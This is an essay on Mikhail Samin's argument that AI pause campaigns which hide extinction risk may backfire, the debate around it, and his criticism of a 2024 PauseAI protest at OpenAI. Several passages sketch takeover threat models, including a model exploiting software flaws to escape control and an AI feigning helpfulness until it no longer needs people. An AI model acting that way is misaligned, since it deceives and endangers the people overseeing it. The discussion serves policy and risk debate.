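# Mikhail Samin's argument that calls for an AI pause can backfire if they do not explain extinction risk

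## The 2023 post and its argument

In August 2023 Mikhail Samin, who wants governments to stop anyone from building AI that could kill everyone, argued that some campaigning for that cause might make the catastrophe harder to prevent. He objected that some campaigners called for an AI pause (a halt, by law or treaty, to training AI systems more capable than existing ones) or for milder AI regulation without giving their real reason, which was existential risk. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. In this debate it mostly means the risk that AI kills everyone.

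### The campaigns of 2023

Public campaigning for a pause was then about five months old. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much narrower statement, a single sentence that put "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

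According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold the same month and founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the March letter inspired the group's name. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels, where it demanded a pause and a government summit on AI risks (PauseAI, 2023).

Samin came to the subject from Russian opposition politics. He says on his LessWrong profile that he co-founded the Moscow branch of the democratic movement Vesna, coordinated election observers in a district of the city and wrote appeals that won court cases against the government. He now runs two small nonprofits that work on AI governance. He criticises pause campaigners as an ally. In a 2025 copy of his personal site, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 70 to 85 per cent and concludes that governments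 must be able to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI before people know how to do it safely.

Samin published *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023) on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. The post is dated 27 August 2023 in the archive of GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum. "Net-negative" means doing more harm than good overall. Samin gave three reasons, from most to least important: laws passed for other reasons can get in the way of laws meant to prevent extinction, talk of dangerous AI can make governments want it, and campaigners who stray outside their expertise lose credibility.

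### Laws passed for other reasons

Samin guessed that politicians who tried to prevent technological progress either lost, or their countries did. He thought governments had learned from this to manage a technology's effects and not restrict its development. But a law that would prevent extinction has to keep everyone from building superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks, until somebody has solved alignment. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Samin considered governments extremely unlikely to pass such a law unless they heard arguments that nobody could have made about earlier civilian technologies. Warnings about job losses don't qualify, because people also made them about the power loom.

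Other AI laws are easier to get. Samin's examples were rules that make AI companies liable for the harm their models cause, and bans on public access to models that have enough knowledge of biology to help develop a new pathogen or that users can jailbreak (prompt into doing what their safeguards forbid). He called these proposals "great" but worried about what would happen once they succeeded.

Samin described a hypothetical in which campaigners persuade lawmakers to act on bioweapons, jailbreaks and explainability, the demand that people be able to understand why a model produced a given output. Progress seems to slow. OpenAI then invests $2 billion in making GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical model, resistant to jailbreaks, and Anthropic builds and sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Once the companies have dealt with the problems the law covers, they continue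 scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power. They keep these models in check with scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. At some point the whole system starts to pursue alien goals and succeeds, and everyone dies a little later than they would have without the law.

The example depends on the kind of problem the lawmakers chose. Engineers with enough money may well stop jailbreaks and filter out dangerous biology. The law then gives no grounds for further restraint, even though a model that no user can jailbreak may still have goals its makers never intended.

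Samin described what an advocate would need in order to get the law tightened later. The officials would have to keep listening after the bill had moved past the stage at which they wanted outside advice. They would have to accept that AI poses another danger, far larger than the ones they had legislated about. They would also have to stay friendly after learning that the advocate had worried about extinction all along without telling them. The advocate would then need to win over everyone else with a say in the amendment, many of whom supported the original law for its stated reasons.

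Samin considered that last step the hardest because some lawmakers may have accepted the original law on an implicit understanding that the economic benefits of AI would only be delayed until models stopped helping with bioweapons and resisted jailbreaks. Once the companies meet both conditions, the advocate has to explain that the country still cannot have the benefits, for an unrelated reason. Samin expected the issue to easily become partisan at this point, with the AI companies opposing the advocate.

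The original campaign is net-negative, though, only if its law makes a better law less likely than it would have been with no law at all. A law that merely delays the catastrophe does some good, or at worst wastes the campaigners' time. Samin supports his claim with the account of amendment just given, in which trust has been used up, lawmakers feel they have already honoured a bargain, and officials have settled into the existing rules. This is plausible reasoning about how legislatures behave, but he gave no example of a safety law that blocked a stronger one. His charge applies where the law permits the training of potentially dangerous systems and also lacks a robust mechanism for turning it into a prohibition, so a campaigner who builds in such a mechanism escapes much of the charge.

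### Danger as an advertisement

Samin gave a lower ranking to the risk that calling AI dangerous also tells people it is powerful, since some listeners care mainly about power. He predicted that intelligence agencies would hear points about capabilities "ten times louder" than points about danger. His example was compute governance, the control of who may obtain and use the specialised chips on which companies train AI. If a campaigner defends it as a way to keep criminals and hostile states from getting models that can hack everything, an official might decide that his own country needs such a model first. Samin wanted nobody to train models with dangerous capabilities, explicitly including a military that hopes to get them before its enemies do.

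Explaining extinction risk is supposed to remove this temptation because, unlike a weapon that obeys its owner, a system that kills its owner and everyone else is not worth racing for. *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction*, a later, unsigned campaign page, illustrates this by quoting testimony to the British House of Commons about an imaginary button on Mars. The button is labelled "geopolitical dominance", but pressing it kills everyone. If all governments understand this, none of them starts a space race to reach it.

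Samin's post does not address a weakness in his remedy. To explain why AI might kill everyone, a campaigner has to explain that it may become better than people at science, persuasion and hacking. If agencies hear claims about capability ten times louder than claims about danger, they will hear an honest account of extinction risk the same way, unless they also grasp that nobody would be able to control the system. Samin's advice therefore reduces the danger of a race only among listeners who understand both the capability and the lack of control.

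### Speaking outside one's expertise

His remaining reason concerned credibility. He gave the example of an advocacy group, which he did not name, whose web page said that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack literally everything, shut down the internet and cause the collapse of society. If a policymaker showed the page to a cybersecurity expert, he wrote, the expert would reply that events would not go that way even if AI could hack at that level, and that the people behind the page did not know what they were talking about. The policymaker would then have reason to doubt everything else the group said, including about extinction. Samin added that the page might have encouraged investment in AI for cyberattacks. He contacted the group, and it made some changes.

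He objected to the forecast in a footnote, arguing that the people who train a powerful model can use it to find and patch vulnerabilities. Even when such models are widely available, he expected them to reveal more bugs that defenders could fix than bugs that attackers could exploit. Companies that keep their source code private have a further advantage because they can inspect the code, while attackers must probe the running system from outside. He added that bad actors have little to gain from shutting down the internet. In a second footnote, he argued that an AI able to find and exploit serious flaws much faster than people is probably already close to being able to escape human control and kill everyone, so societal collapse caused by criminals is the wrong thing to fear at that stage.

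The technical question was more open than the anecdote suggests. PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, a later page with no known connection to the one Samin criticised, argues that defenders are at a disadvantage once a model is widely distributed. Writing, releasing and installing a patch takes longer than launching an attack, and an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender must find them all. But the page also says AI could dramatically improve security if developers used each new model to fix software before releasing it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who has the model first and for how long, and the AI systems of 2026 have since tested this. Samin himself wrote that he was not a cybersecurity expert. This was consistent with his rule, which allowed amateurs to speak but asked people without a detailed, mechanical understanding of a problem to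 state how sure they were and to point to those who knew more.

He applied the rule to extinction risk too. He thought that many people who call for AI regulation lack the technical background to explain why AI might kill everyone, and that staff at the leading laboratories might be able to predict all their arguments and prepare replies. This is in tension with his main recommendation, because he was asking campaigners to centre their case on a subject he thought many of them could not explain.

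### What the argument assumes

Samin's argument relies on the distinction between a real aim and a proxy goal, which people pursue in its place because the two usually go together. He saw slowing AI as a "leaky" proxy for preventing an existential catastrophe. A campaign that measures its success in months of delay will count the laws in his example as victories. He asked campaigners to check that their theory of change, their account of how an action leads to the result they want, ended in preventing extinction.

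Samin wrote in one sentence of the post that a couple more years would not be enough to solve alignment. Most people who want a pause would disagree, because they expect delay to give researchers the time to solve it. He had given his reasons a month earlier in *Please wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* (2023), where he described training as a powerful search through possible neural networks for one that scores well on some measure. Some of the possible minds in that space are aligned with human interests, he wrote, but nobody knows how to define them or steer the search towards them. He compared this to launching a rocket at the Moon with plenty of explosives but no equations for gravity and no knowledge of where the Moon is, when a miss means that everyone dies and ruling out particular wrong directions helps little.

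He was equally doubtful about having many AI models watch over each other, because keeping the parts of a system in balance does not determine what the whole system will pursue. He knew that people can do useful work for someone whose aims they do not share, and as an election observer in Russia he had arranged incentives so that commission members found it easier to follow the law than to break it. He also did not think AI could do the missing research, because a system capable enough to help meaningfully would already be dangerous. In a footnote to the August post, he told alignment researchers that if they thought scalable oversight could work by default in less than 20 years, they might be losing sight of the hard parts.

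The argument depends heavily on this pessimism about alignment. If alignment is two or three years of work away, a law that delays AI by that long may save everyone, whatever reasons its sponsors gave. If it is decades away, only a lasting prohibition will be enough, and a short delay's effect on the chances of getting one matters more than the delay itself.

Samin's other large assumption is that politicians and voters can follow a simplified version of the real argument. He complained that many advocates do not treat them as grown-ups who can. He also thought the argument had an advantage over everything else competing for their attention, because many experts say that this problem will kill everyone soon unless somebody does something highly unusual. The statement of May 2023 had just made the experts' concern easier to show. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023),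 published in *TIME* that March, makes a similar point. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that people new to the subject deserve to hear honestly what survival would take, and that such a large demand can pass only if policymakers realise where business as usual leads.

This confidence is in some tension with Samin's pessimism about amending laws. He expects legislators to be too set in their ways to extend an AI statute to a new danger, yet open enough to pass an unprecedented ban. He could reply that lawmakers who hear about extinction at the start have no bargain to defend and no reason to feel misled. That is a reasonable answer, but it is a claim about how people react, and in August 2023 he offered little evidence for it beyond his own conversations.

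### Extra years and the chance of survival

In his first footnote, Samin answered campaigners who might accept every step so far but still want the delay because dying later is better than dying sooner. He granted that giving 8 billion people a couple more years has real value. But if the same work lowers the chance that humanity survives, he argued, that value must be weighed against the change in probability multiplied by the number and value of all future lives. He thought this second quantity was probably much larger.

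He gave no figures, but a rough calculation illustrates the comparison. Two more years for 8 billion people add up to 16 billion years of life. If these people would live another 40 years on average without a catastrophe, their survival is worth 320 billion years of life, so a policy that gave them the two extra years but lowered the chance of survival by five percentage points would only break even. If we also count a trillion future people who would live 70 years each, the break-even point drops to just over 0.02 percentage points.

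Samin addressed the footnote to people who care about future generations. He suggested that anyone who does not might do better to leave AI aside and give to charities that prolong life most cheaply. He seems to have conceded more than he needed to, since by his arithmetic a loss of more than five percentage points in the chance of survival would outweigh the delay even for someone who counts only people now alive. By the same arithmetic, if a delay raises that chance by even a small fraction of a point, because researchers learn something or the public has time to become alarmed, it is worth far more than the extra years alone. The conclusion depends on whether laws passed for other reasons raise or lower the chance of survival, and the footnote relies on the main text's answer.

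### Honesty, advice and hedges

Samin also objected to concealment on moral grounds, even if it worked. He considered it dishonest to propose regulation because of extinction risk while presenting it as something else, and told his readers not to do it. He also thought it wrong to back policies one does not believe in to pass for an expert and gain influence for later use. As a practical test, he suggested that a plan is bad if it stops working when the people one hopes to befriend read a newspaper article about Luddites who infiltrate political elites because they fear the Terminator.

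Samin recommended carefully explaining why x-risk is real before promoting any particular bill. He wrote that the explanation might matter more, provided that the form of the regulation stays open. He believed that certain groups have enough combined influence to bring about regulation aimed at the problem once every member is persuaded and knows that the others are too. This mutual knowledge matters because an official who thinks no one else is worried about extinction has little reason to act. Specialists in AI governance could then work out the details, with support from people who understood what the rules were for. He also urged campaigners to hold premortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and asks why, and to find outsiders who could help.

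The unsigned moratorium page illustrates this kind of advocacy. It opens with extinction and a call to stop large training runs, explains at length how training works and why alignment is unsolved, and then details the proposed limits. It also recommends licensing and security rules against nearer dangers such as bioweapons, as a framework that "could be later adapted" to existential risk. Samin's post gives reasons to doubt that this adaptation would happen when a campaign conceals its purpose, but those reasons are much weaker here because a lawmaker would have seen the larger danger named in the page's title.

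Samin hedged his case heavily. He wrote "might be" in the title and criticized only "some" advocacy. He described his reasoning as "handwavy models" backed by relevant experience, and his Effective Altruism Forum profile mentions that he grew up running political campaigns. He reported seeing documents that would have done harm if important people had read them, and said that the writers accepted some of his objections and changed the texts. He quoted none of these documents, so readers had to take his word for how common the problem was. He praised people in advocacy as smart and caring, and allowed that slowing AI might help somewhat. He also accepted that honest arguments for slowing AI that leave out x-risk might be fine if people made them with extreme care. By May 2024 he had added two notes to the post saying that his views had moved further.

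## Replies from supporters of advocacy, and Samin's changes of mind

Most people who objected to Samin's post on LessWrong accepted that a badly chosen law could get in the way of a better one, but they doubted that this would happen often, or that campaigners had a better option than asking for the laws they could get.

### Near-term policies alongside talk of extinction

One commenter on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* called the question a classic debate about realpolitik and argued that campaigners can warn about extinction while also asking for laws that legislators find easier to accept, such as a duty to evaluate models before release. The commenter thought many people already did both, talking loudly about near-term policies and mentioning extinction as far as they thought it politically useful. The commenter expected this work to slow AI somewhat and to build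 the knowledge and contacts needed to campaign for stronger laws, but conceded that such near-term policies may not directly reduce existential risk if alignment is hard.

Samin had not ruled out this combination, since he objected to sponsors who hide their reasons. But an advocate who mentions extinction only when it is "politically useful" will leave it out of the meetings where it is least welcome, and the officials in those meetings are the most likely to feel misled later. The commenter thought this fear unrealistic, because people in public life often say things to fit in with their side. That may be true, but officials who assume that advocates talk this way also have a reason to discount the warning about extinction when it comes.

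Another commenter agreed with Samin and pointed to Michael Cohen, who had talked at the House of Commons that January about AI killing everyone. The commenter wrote that once policymakers want to understand the problem, playing down extinction only makes them less worried and more dismissive. Samin asked whether an advocate would lose anything by mentioning extinction if government experts had already confirmed the advocate's competence on, say, bioweapons, and nobody in the thread gave an example of an advocate who had lost anything that way.

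### Flawed laws and slow takeoff

Another commenter supported even imperfect regulation to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that people take seriously. The commenter argued that governments first had to get used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight.

The commenter's case depended on the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If takeoff is extremely fast, the commenter thought the only ways out were to solve alignment or stop AI development altogether, and that stopping was politically impossible. If takeoff is slow, there may be warning shots (serious but survivable accidents or misuse that alert the public and governments). In that case, a flawed law would be a better starting point than no law, although the commenter added that this depended on the law.

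Samin replied that if survival is hard in the one world we live in, people should try to save everyone and not hope for a slow takeoff. He also doubted that takeoff could stay slow for long. He imagined Meta using hundreds of thousands of chips to train a model as smart as the smartest humans, which would then need far less computing power to run. Such a model could work on many tasks at once, much faster than people. If it could also find and exploit software flaws that nobody else knew about, it could break into other machines and use them to run even faster. Samin thought it could then kill everyone without first improving itself.

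Samin expected little from warning shots. He thought they would make some regulation easier to pass, but would also encourage governments to invest in AI by demonstrating its power. He wrote that officials think of AI as a powerful gun that also produces money. They understand why criminals should not have the gun, and a laboratory can satisfy these officials by training its models where criminals cannot reach them. Officials do not consider that the gun might act on its own unless somebody explains this to them.

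### The 80/20 calculation

The commenter answered that nobody knows whether takeoff will be slow or fast, and compared two strategies under that uncertainty. The commenter did not define them, but in context strategy A is to push for whatever regulation is achievable, and strategy B is to try to persuade governments to stop dangerous AI altogether. The commenter's example assumes that slow takeoff is 80 per cent likely and fast takeoff 20 per cent. It also assumes that A has a 50 per cent chance of working if takeoff is slow and no chance if it is fast, while B has a 5 per cent chance either way. A's overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, against 5 per cent for B.

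The result does not depend much on the 80 per cent figure. If the probability of slow takeoff is *p*, A succeeds with probability 0.5*p*, which is more than 5 per cent whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. Someone who thought fast takeoff 85 per cent likely would still choose A, because its chance of success would be 7.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the alternative.

The result depends far more on the 50 per cent chance given to A in a slow world, for which the commenter gave no argument. Samin expected little from short delays or from laws against jailbreaks and bioweapons, so he would put that chance much lower. If it is below 6.25 per cent, B does better even when slow takeoff is 80 per cent likely.

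The calculation also treats A and B as alternatives, although campaigners can pursue both. If the two succeed or fail independently for a given takeoff speed, the chance that at least one works is 52.5 per cent if takeoff is slow, 5 per cent if it is fast, and 43 per cent overall. Samin's main worry was that A makes B harder. This hardly matters on the commenter's numbers, because the total falls only to 40 per cent even if A makes B impossible. But if B has a 30 per cent chance, pursuing both gives 58 per cent, and the same interference lowers the total by 18 points. B alone is a better choice than A alone only if B's chance is above 40 per cent.

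So if A's odds are near 50 per cent, Samin's warning matters only to people who think that explaining extinction risk has a much better chance than 5 per cent. He seems to have been one of them. He wrote in the thread, without giving a number, that persuading any one person is possible, though it takes resources, and that persuading everyone in certain groups would significantly raise the odds of survival.

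One of the commenter's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff supports Samin's argument. The commenter argued that an AI would gain nothing by killing people until it could maintain its own hardware and infrastructure without them. If the necessary technology is hard to develop, the AI will behave nicely and supply us with robotics until everything is in place. This would give people more time but no warning shots, and the AI would look helpful to a government that regulates only visible harms. The commenter's other reason was that language models learn from human writing, which may make them less alien, and less inclined to kill as a first step, than an agent trained to pursue one specific goal.

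By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on more than their opening comments suggested. The commenter wanted campaigners to raise extinction right away, so that people would respond more coherently to a warning shot, but doubted that anyone would take drastic measures on purely theoretical grounds. *Explaining the Joke*, a post in defence of pausing, similarly argues that society's reaction to a warning shot will depend on the narratives and policies people have prepared in advance. Its author grants that campaigning with the wrong rationale might backfire in extreme cases, but does not think this applies to campaigning for a pause.

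### Starting from what voters already worry about

Another commenter shared Samin's concern about accidentally blocking better laws but thought politics left little choice. The commenter argued that politicians think in short electoral cycles and that voters worry about things like deepfakes. A bill aimed only at extinction would use up a lot of political capital, and people who talk about nothing else come across as "a bit out there". The commenter suggested regulating in steps and treating early, simple laws as experiments to inform later ones.

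The point about electoral cycles is weaker than it looks if Samin is right about timing, because a catastrophe may come within a few years, during current politicians' careers. Experiments in lawmaking also need observable results. After a law on deepfakes passes, people can see whether deepfakes become rarer, but they will not learn much about whether the next model can escape human control. Each correction also requires an amendment, the step Samin considered hardest.

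Opposition to data centres in the United States gives the commenter's view more support than it had in 2023. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against them because they fear higher water and electricity bills and expect distant shareholders to take the profits. No campaign about extinction has mobilised people on that scale. But a developer could satisfy many of these groups by supplying its own power and using less water, just as the companies in Samin's example satisfied lawmakers by fixing jailbreaks.

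It is also unclear how many people recruited through other concerns go on to worry about extinction. One PauseAI campaigner originally expected them to do so, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals, but gave up this view after about a year of reflection at the organisation. Recruiting through other concerns had been harder than expected, and an appeal through a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art had produced nothing.

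Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* proposes, as a compromise, that advocates look for policies that reduce AI risk and genuinely serve another goal, without promoting safety measures under false pretences. One example is using AI to develop vaccines, which appeals to politicians interested in growth and could also protect people against pathogens engineered with AI. This meets Samin's demand for honesty but not his other demand, because a vaccine programme does nothing to stop a company from training a system it cannot control.

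### Elmore's case for a public campaign

Holly Elmore, who later organised the OpenAI protest that Samin criticised, made the broader case for taking the issue to the public. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she told The Inside View that she had followed AI safety for about ten years but started working on it only in April 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause. She said people in the field had long assumed that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think them crazy, but then polls showed strong support for regulation. Others were less enthusiastic about public campaigning than she had expected, so she began setting up PauseAI US herself.

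Elmore argued in 2023 that AI safety was using only half of the available methods, because its people worked inside companies and governments while almost nobody put pressure on those institutions from outside. She drew on her experience in animal advocacy, where radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable and give companies a reason to deal with the moderates. She thought campaigners should show what the public wanted a law to achieve, and did not need to draft policy because legislators would settle the wording.

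Elmore's demand for a pause answers part of Samin's argument. A pause stops the training itself, so companies cannot escape it by fixing one fault, and it restrains them whether its supporters fear unemployment, disinformation or extinction. She also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before building it. Such a rule would prevent the training of a dangerous model without anyone having to amend the law, provided that the law's definition of "safe" covered loss of control. If legislators wrote the definition with only job losses or bioweapons in mind, Samin's problem would return when they decided whether to lift the pause.

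The two disagreed more directly about the value of delay. Elmore pointed out that American environmental law only requires agencies to assess the effects of certain projects, but a federal assessment takes 3.4 years on average. She thought a similar delay for AI would be a godsend if catastrophe might be five years away. Samin did not expect a couple of years to be enough.

She saw politicisation as the greatest danger of public campaigning. She feared that if Donald Trump came out for pausing AI, his opponents might quickly turn against the idea. To prevent this, she wanted a coalition too diverse to be identified with one party. But members of a diverse coalition support a pause for different reasons, and some may be content to end it long before others. Samin wanted the people behind a law to share a single reason and to know that they shared it. Such a coalition is steadier but starts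 out much smaller.

Length is also a practical problem. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, one speaker recalls a protest sign that read only "Careful Now", because little else that the speaker could fully endorse would fit. The dialogue similarly defends "Pause AI" as a slogan because a full account of the policy would be too confusing. A slogan can hardly explain extinction risk as carefully as Samin asked, but the leaflet or conversation that follows it can.

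Nora Belrose (2023) made a different argument in the same period. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she opposed the pause itself, which she expected to harm alignment research, make a fast takeoff more likely and move AI development to less careful countries.

### Whether governments were already racing

Another LessWrong writer who supported a pause also worried, like Samin, that warnings might attract governments to AI. The writer recalled that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first warned about powerful AI, many readers concluded that nobody should build it, but a few concluded that they had better build it first. The writer thought those warnings had still been worthwhile because they also created the field of alignment research, but expected governments to split in the same way and do more damage. The writer put the odds that pause advocacy does more good than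 harm at about 50:50.

Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, replied that AI's potential was already widely known. ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history, OpenAI openly said it wanted to build AI with general human abilities, and investors were putting in billions. He credited advocacy with making the public aware of the danger as well. Another commenter argued that the race between companies was enough to end the world by itself, and that governments joining it might even slow it down by dividing the available talent and chips.

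The writer answered that attention is a matter of degree, and that governments could still give AI less of it. This is the better framing, because officials who already know about AI might still change their plans if they heard more. One commenter observed that governments did not yet seem committed to training their own leading models for military use, probably because they doubted they could keep up with private companies. If so, warnings could still have done harm in 2023, though probably less than the companies' own publicity.

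Another reply was close to Samin's own remedy. The commenter wrote that nuclear weapons can deter an enemy, but an engineered pandemic would harm everyone and deter nobody. Governments would have less reason to race for superintelligence if they saw it as more like the pandemic.

### What Samin changed

Samin revised some of his advice after talking to people who work in policy, including some in Washington. In a follow-up comment on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, he wrote that it might be fine for advocates to use other risks to get a meeting, as long as they then also talk about existential risk. This partly concedes the point to the commenters who wanted to start with present concerns, but it leaves his main argument mostly intact, because lawmakers still hear about extinction before agreeing to any law.

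Samin also learned that opening with a draft bill and the reasons for it works better with many policymakers. In the post, he had suggested that explaining the danger might matter more than proposing any particular law.

The conversations made him more cautious on other points. He now thought it dangerous to approach policymakers without first consulting lawyers and people with policy experience, whether or not one planned to mention extinction, and he advised taking someone experienced to the meeting. A newcomer acting alone might wreck another group's work without knowing it. People in Washington told him that several specific mishaps he had worried about had already happened, with the consequences he had expected.

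He also warned against reading much into a friendly reception, since policymakers are nice to everyone, partly in case a visitor becomes important one day. Those who agree to meet after a cold email may have little interest. He suggested judging their interest by how much effort they put into helping. By that standard, polite attention to the argument about extinction is weak evidence that it has persuaded a politician.

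Samin added two notes to the post. In the first, he said he had "somewhat updated" his views and linked to a comment. In the second, he said he had changed his mind further, and that the post and the comment were still useful but no longer fully represented his views. He did not say there what had changed, and none of his later LessWrong posts appears, from its title, to explain it.

Samin's later work suggests that he did not give up his central recommendation. His Effective Altruism Forum profile says his institute develops advertisements and teaching materials meant to help people correctly understand why AI could cause extinction. Early advertisements brought readers to a technical explanation for ten cents a click. In November 2025, Samin published advice on how to be convincing about the existential threat from AI.

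Samin continued to criticise campaigns that pursue a proxy goal. When protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, he objected that attention is a bad goal, since crackpots can get it too. He said campaigners should rely on what sets them apart, which is that their "arguments check out". The DeepMind striker wanted the company to promise to halt development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Samin thought the other companies would never agree unless the US government made them, and asked why the striker did not demand that DeepMind call on the government to stop everyone. He added that he would somewhat change his mind if one of the striker's interviews went viral in the United States with a good message.

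## The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

The disagreement between Samin and Elmore extended to a protest that Elmore led outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices in February 2024. Samin, who attended, accused the organisers of misleading people about what OpenAI was doing.

### How the Pentagon became the small ask

Elmore had planned a general protest against OpenAI before there was any news about the company and the military. Then, on 10 January, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, which covers users of ChatGPT and its other public services. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the old policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy still prohibited harming others or using the services to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer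 mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI said it wanted to make the page clearer, and a spokesperson added that it also wanted to pursue some national security work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the change left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined.

Within a week, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in an interview at Davos that the company was developing open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI had also held initial talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) reported both efforts.

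Elmore made ending OpenAI's work with the Pentagon the protest's small ask, a limited demand that the company could meet at once. The big ask was a pause. In her announcement, she invited people to tell OpenAI "Stop working with the Pentagon!" She wrote that OpenAI had deleted the ban and that the press had then reported the Pentagon as a client. She concluded that nobody could trust a company whose "ethical and safety boundaries can be revised out of convenience". Further down, she included scientists' warnings that AI might destroy humanity. She also argued that people would lose meaning in their lives if artificial general intelligence (AGI) did their jobs for them. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

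Dozens of people came on the evening of 12 February, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. PauseAI ran the event with No AGI, which opposes building AGI even if developers can make it safe. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted a global, indefinite pause on frontier development until it was safe, and that she would be "so happy" if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military.

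### Samin's charge

Samin published his criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. A surviving copy is titled *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024). "EA" here means an effective altruist, a member of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Samin did not hold one of Elmore's errors against her, accepting that it was an honest mistake and that she had corrected it. She had first written that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that states its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She found the mistake before the protest, added a correction note, and told the protesters that changing a usage policy was far less serious.

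Samin objected that the corrected version still left out what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. It included only the claim that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses and then taken the Pentagon on as a client. He argued that readers would imagine weapons or other combat work, when the known projects were cybersecurity tools and talks about veterans, both of which he thought beneficial. He did not dispute that the Pentagon was literally a client, but he complained that omitting the context had given people a false belief that made them more likely to come to the protest.

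Samin's proposed test was that organisers should want people to become more willing to attend as they learn more of the details. One housemate had lost interest in going after learning them. Three participants he spoke to the day after the protest were surprised to hear what OpenAI's military work was. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought this work might be helping Israel. These are only a few people, and Samin picked them, but they show that some of the crowd had come for a mistaken reason. The three surprised participants told him they would gladly have come to a general protest against the race to AGI. Samin would not have objected to one either, and he had encouraged people to attend this one despite the announcement.

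Samin also argued that the policy change had not changed what OpenAI could do for the Pentagon. The old rules covered the public service, and the company could always have signed a separate agreement, even for weapons. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar point in the comments. He wrote that terms of service are mostly promises by users to a company. LessWrong asks users not to flood it with automated requests but makes exceptions for search engines, and he did not consider that breaking a commitment.

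OpenAI's own account supports Elmore more than this suggests. PYMNTS quotes Makanju as saying that OpenAI previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out projects like these. Army Technology quotes a spokesperson saying it was unclear whether the old policy allowed the DARPA work. OpenAI may have been free to ignore its own rules, but it evidently found them awkward enough to change.

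Samin's point also weakens his reassurance about weapons. If a usage policy cannot stop OpenAI from signing a weapons contract, the policy's remaining ban on weapons was poor evidence that the company would not sign one. Elmore made nearly the same complaint to VentureBeat, asking what the policies were for if they did not restrict the company.

### Elmore's defence

Elmore replied that she had never meant to suggest weapons work. She said she had thought about the issue for so long that she no longer saw how a newcomer would read the text, and that her proofreaders knew the subject too well to warn her. In other communications, she had mentioned that OpenAI still banned using its models for weapons, and asked how anyone could know that the next change would not lift that ban too.

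She also defended the demand itself. She saw cybersecurity as "a foot in the door" for more military work, so someone who feared AI weapons had reason to object at the start. She had understood Samin's main points to be that cybersecurity work was harmless, which she did not consider the crux, and that the announcement needed more detail. She wrote that space was limited and that many rationalists, as people in the community around LessWrong call themselves, do not appreciate how extra words weaken a campaign.

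The argument that space was limited is the weakest part of this. Bloomberg had fit both projects into an eight-word headline. The announcement had room for one sentence saying that the work so far was on cybersecurity and that nothing stopped OpenAI from moving on to weapons. That sentence would have expressed her worry better than the text she used.

Elmore conceded that in hindsight she would have removed the language implying hypocrisy, which made sense only while she believed that OpenAI had broken its charter. She said she had been busy with logistics, and when she discovered the error she panicked and corrected it at once without reconsidering the rest. She would still have kept the small ask, because she thought OpenAI's new work with militaries was a good specific thing to ask it to reverse.

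### How the commenters judged it

A commenter named Jason asked how the flyer would read to someone who knew almost nothing about AI safety, leaving aside Elmore's motives. One sentence mentioned harmful military uses, and the next began with "Then" and introduced the Pentagon as a client, so an ordinary reader would connect the two. If Jason had been that reader and had later learned what the work was, Jason would have felt significantly misled, would probably have stopped listening to the group, and would have ended up slightly less concerned about AI safety than without the flyer.

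This is the clearest account in the thread of how such a protest could backfire. Jason added that people who find spin on both sides tend to do nothing, which usually helps the more powerful side. But the harm occurs only if the reader later learns the details, and many people who glance at a flyer never do. Jason declined to call the flyer deceptive because the word implies intent, and Elmore thanked Jason for the analysis.

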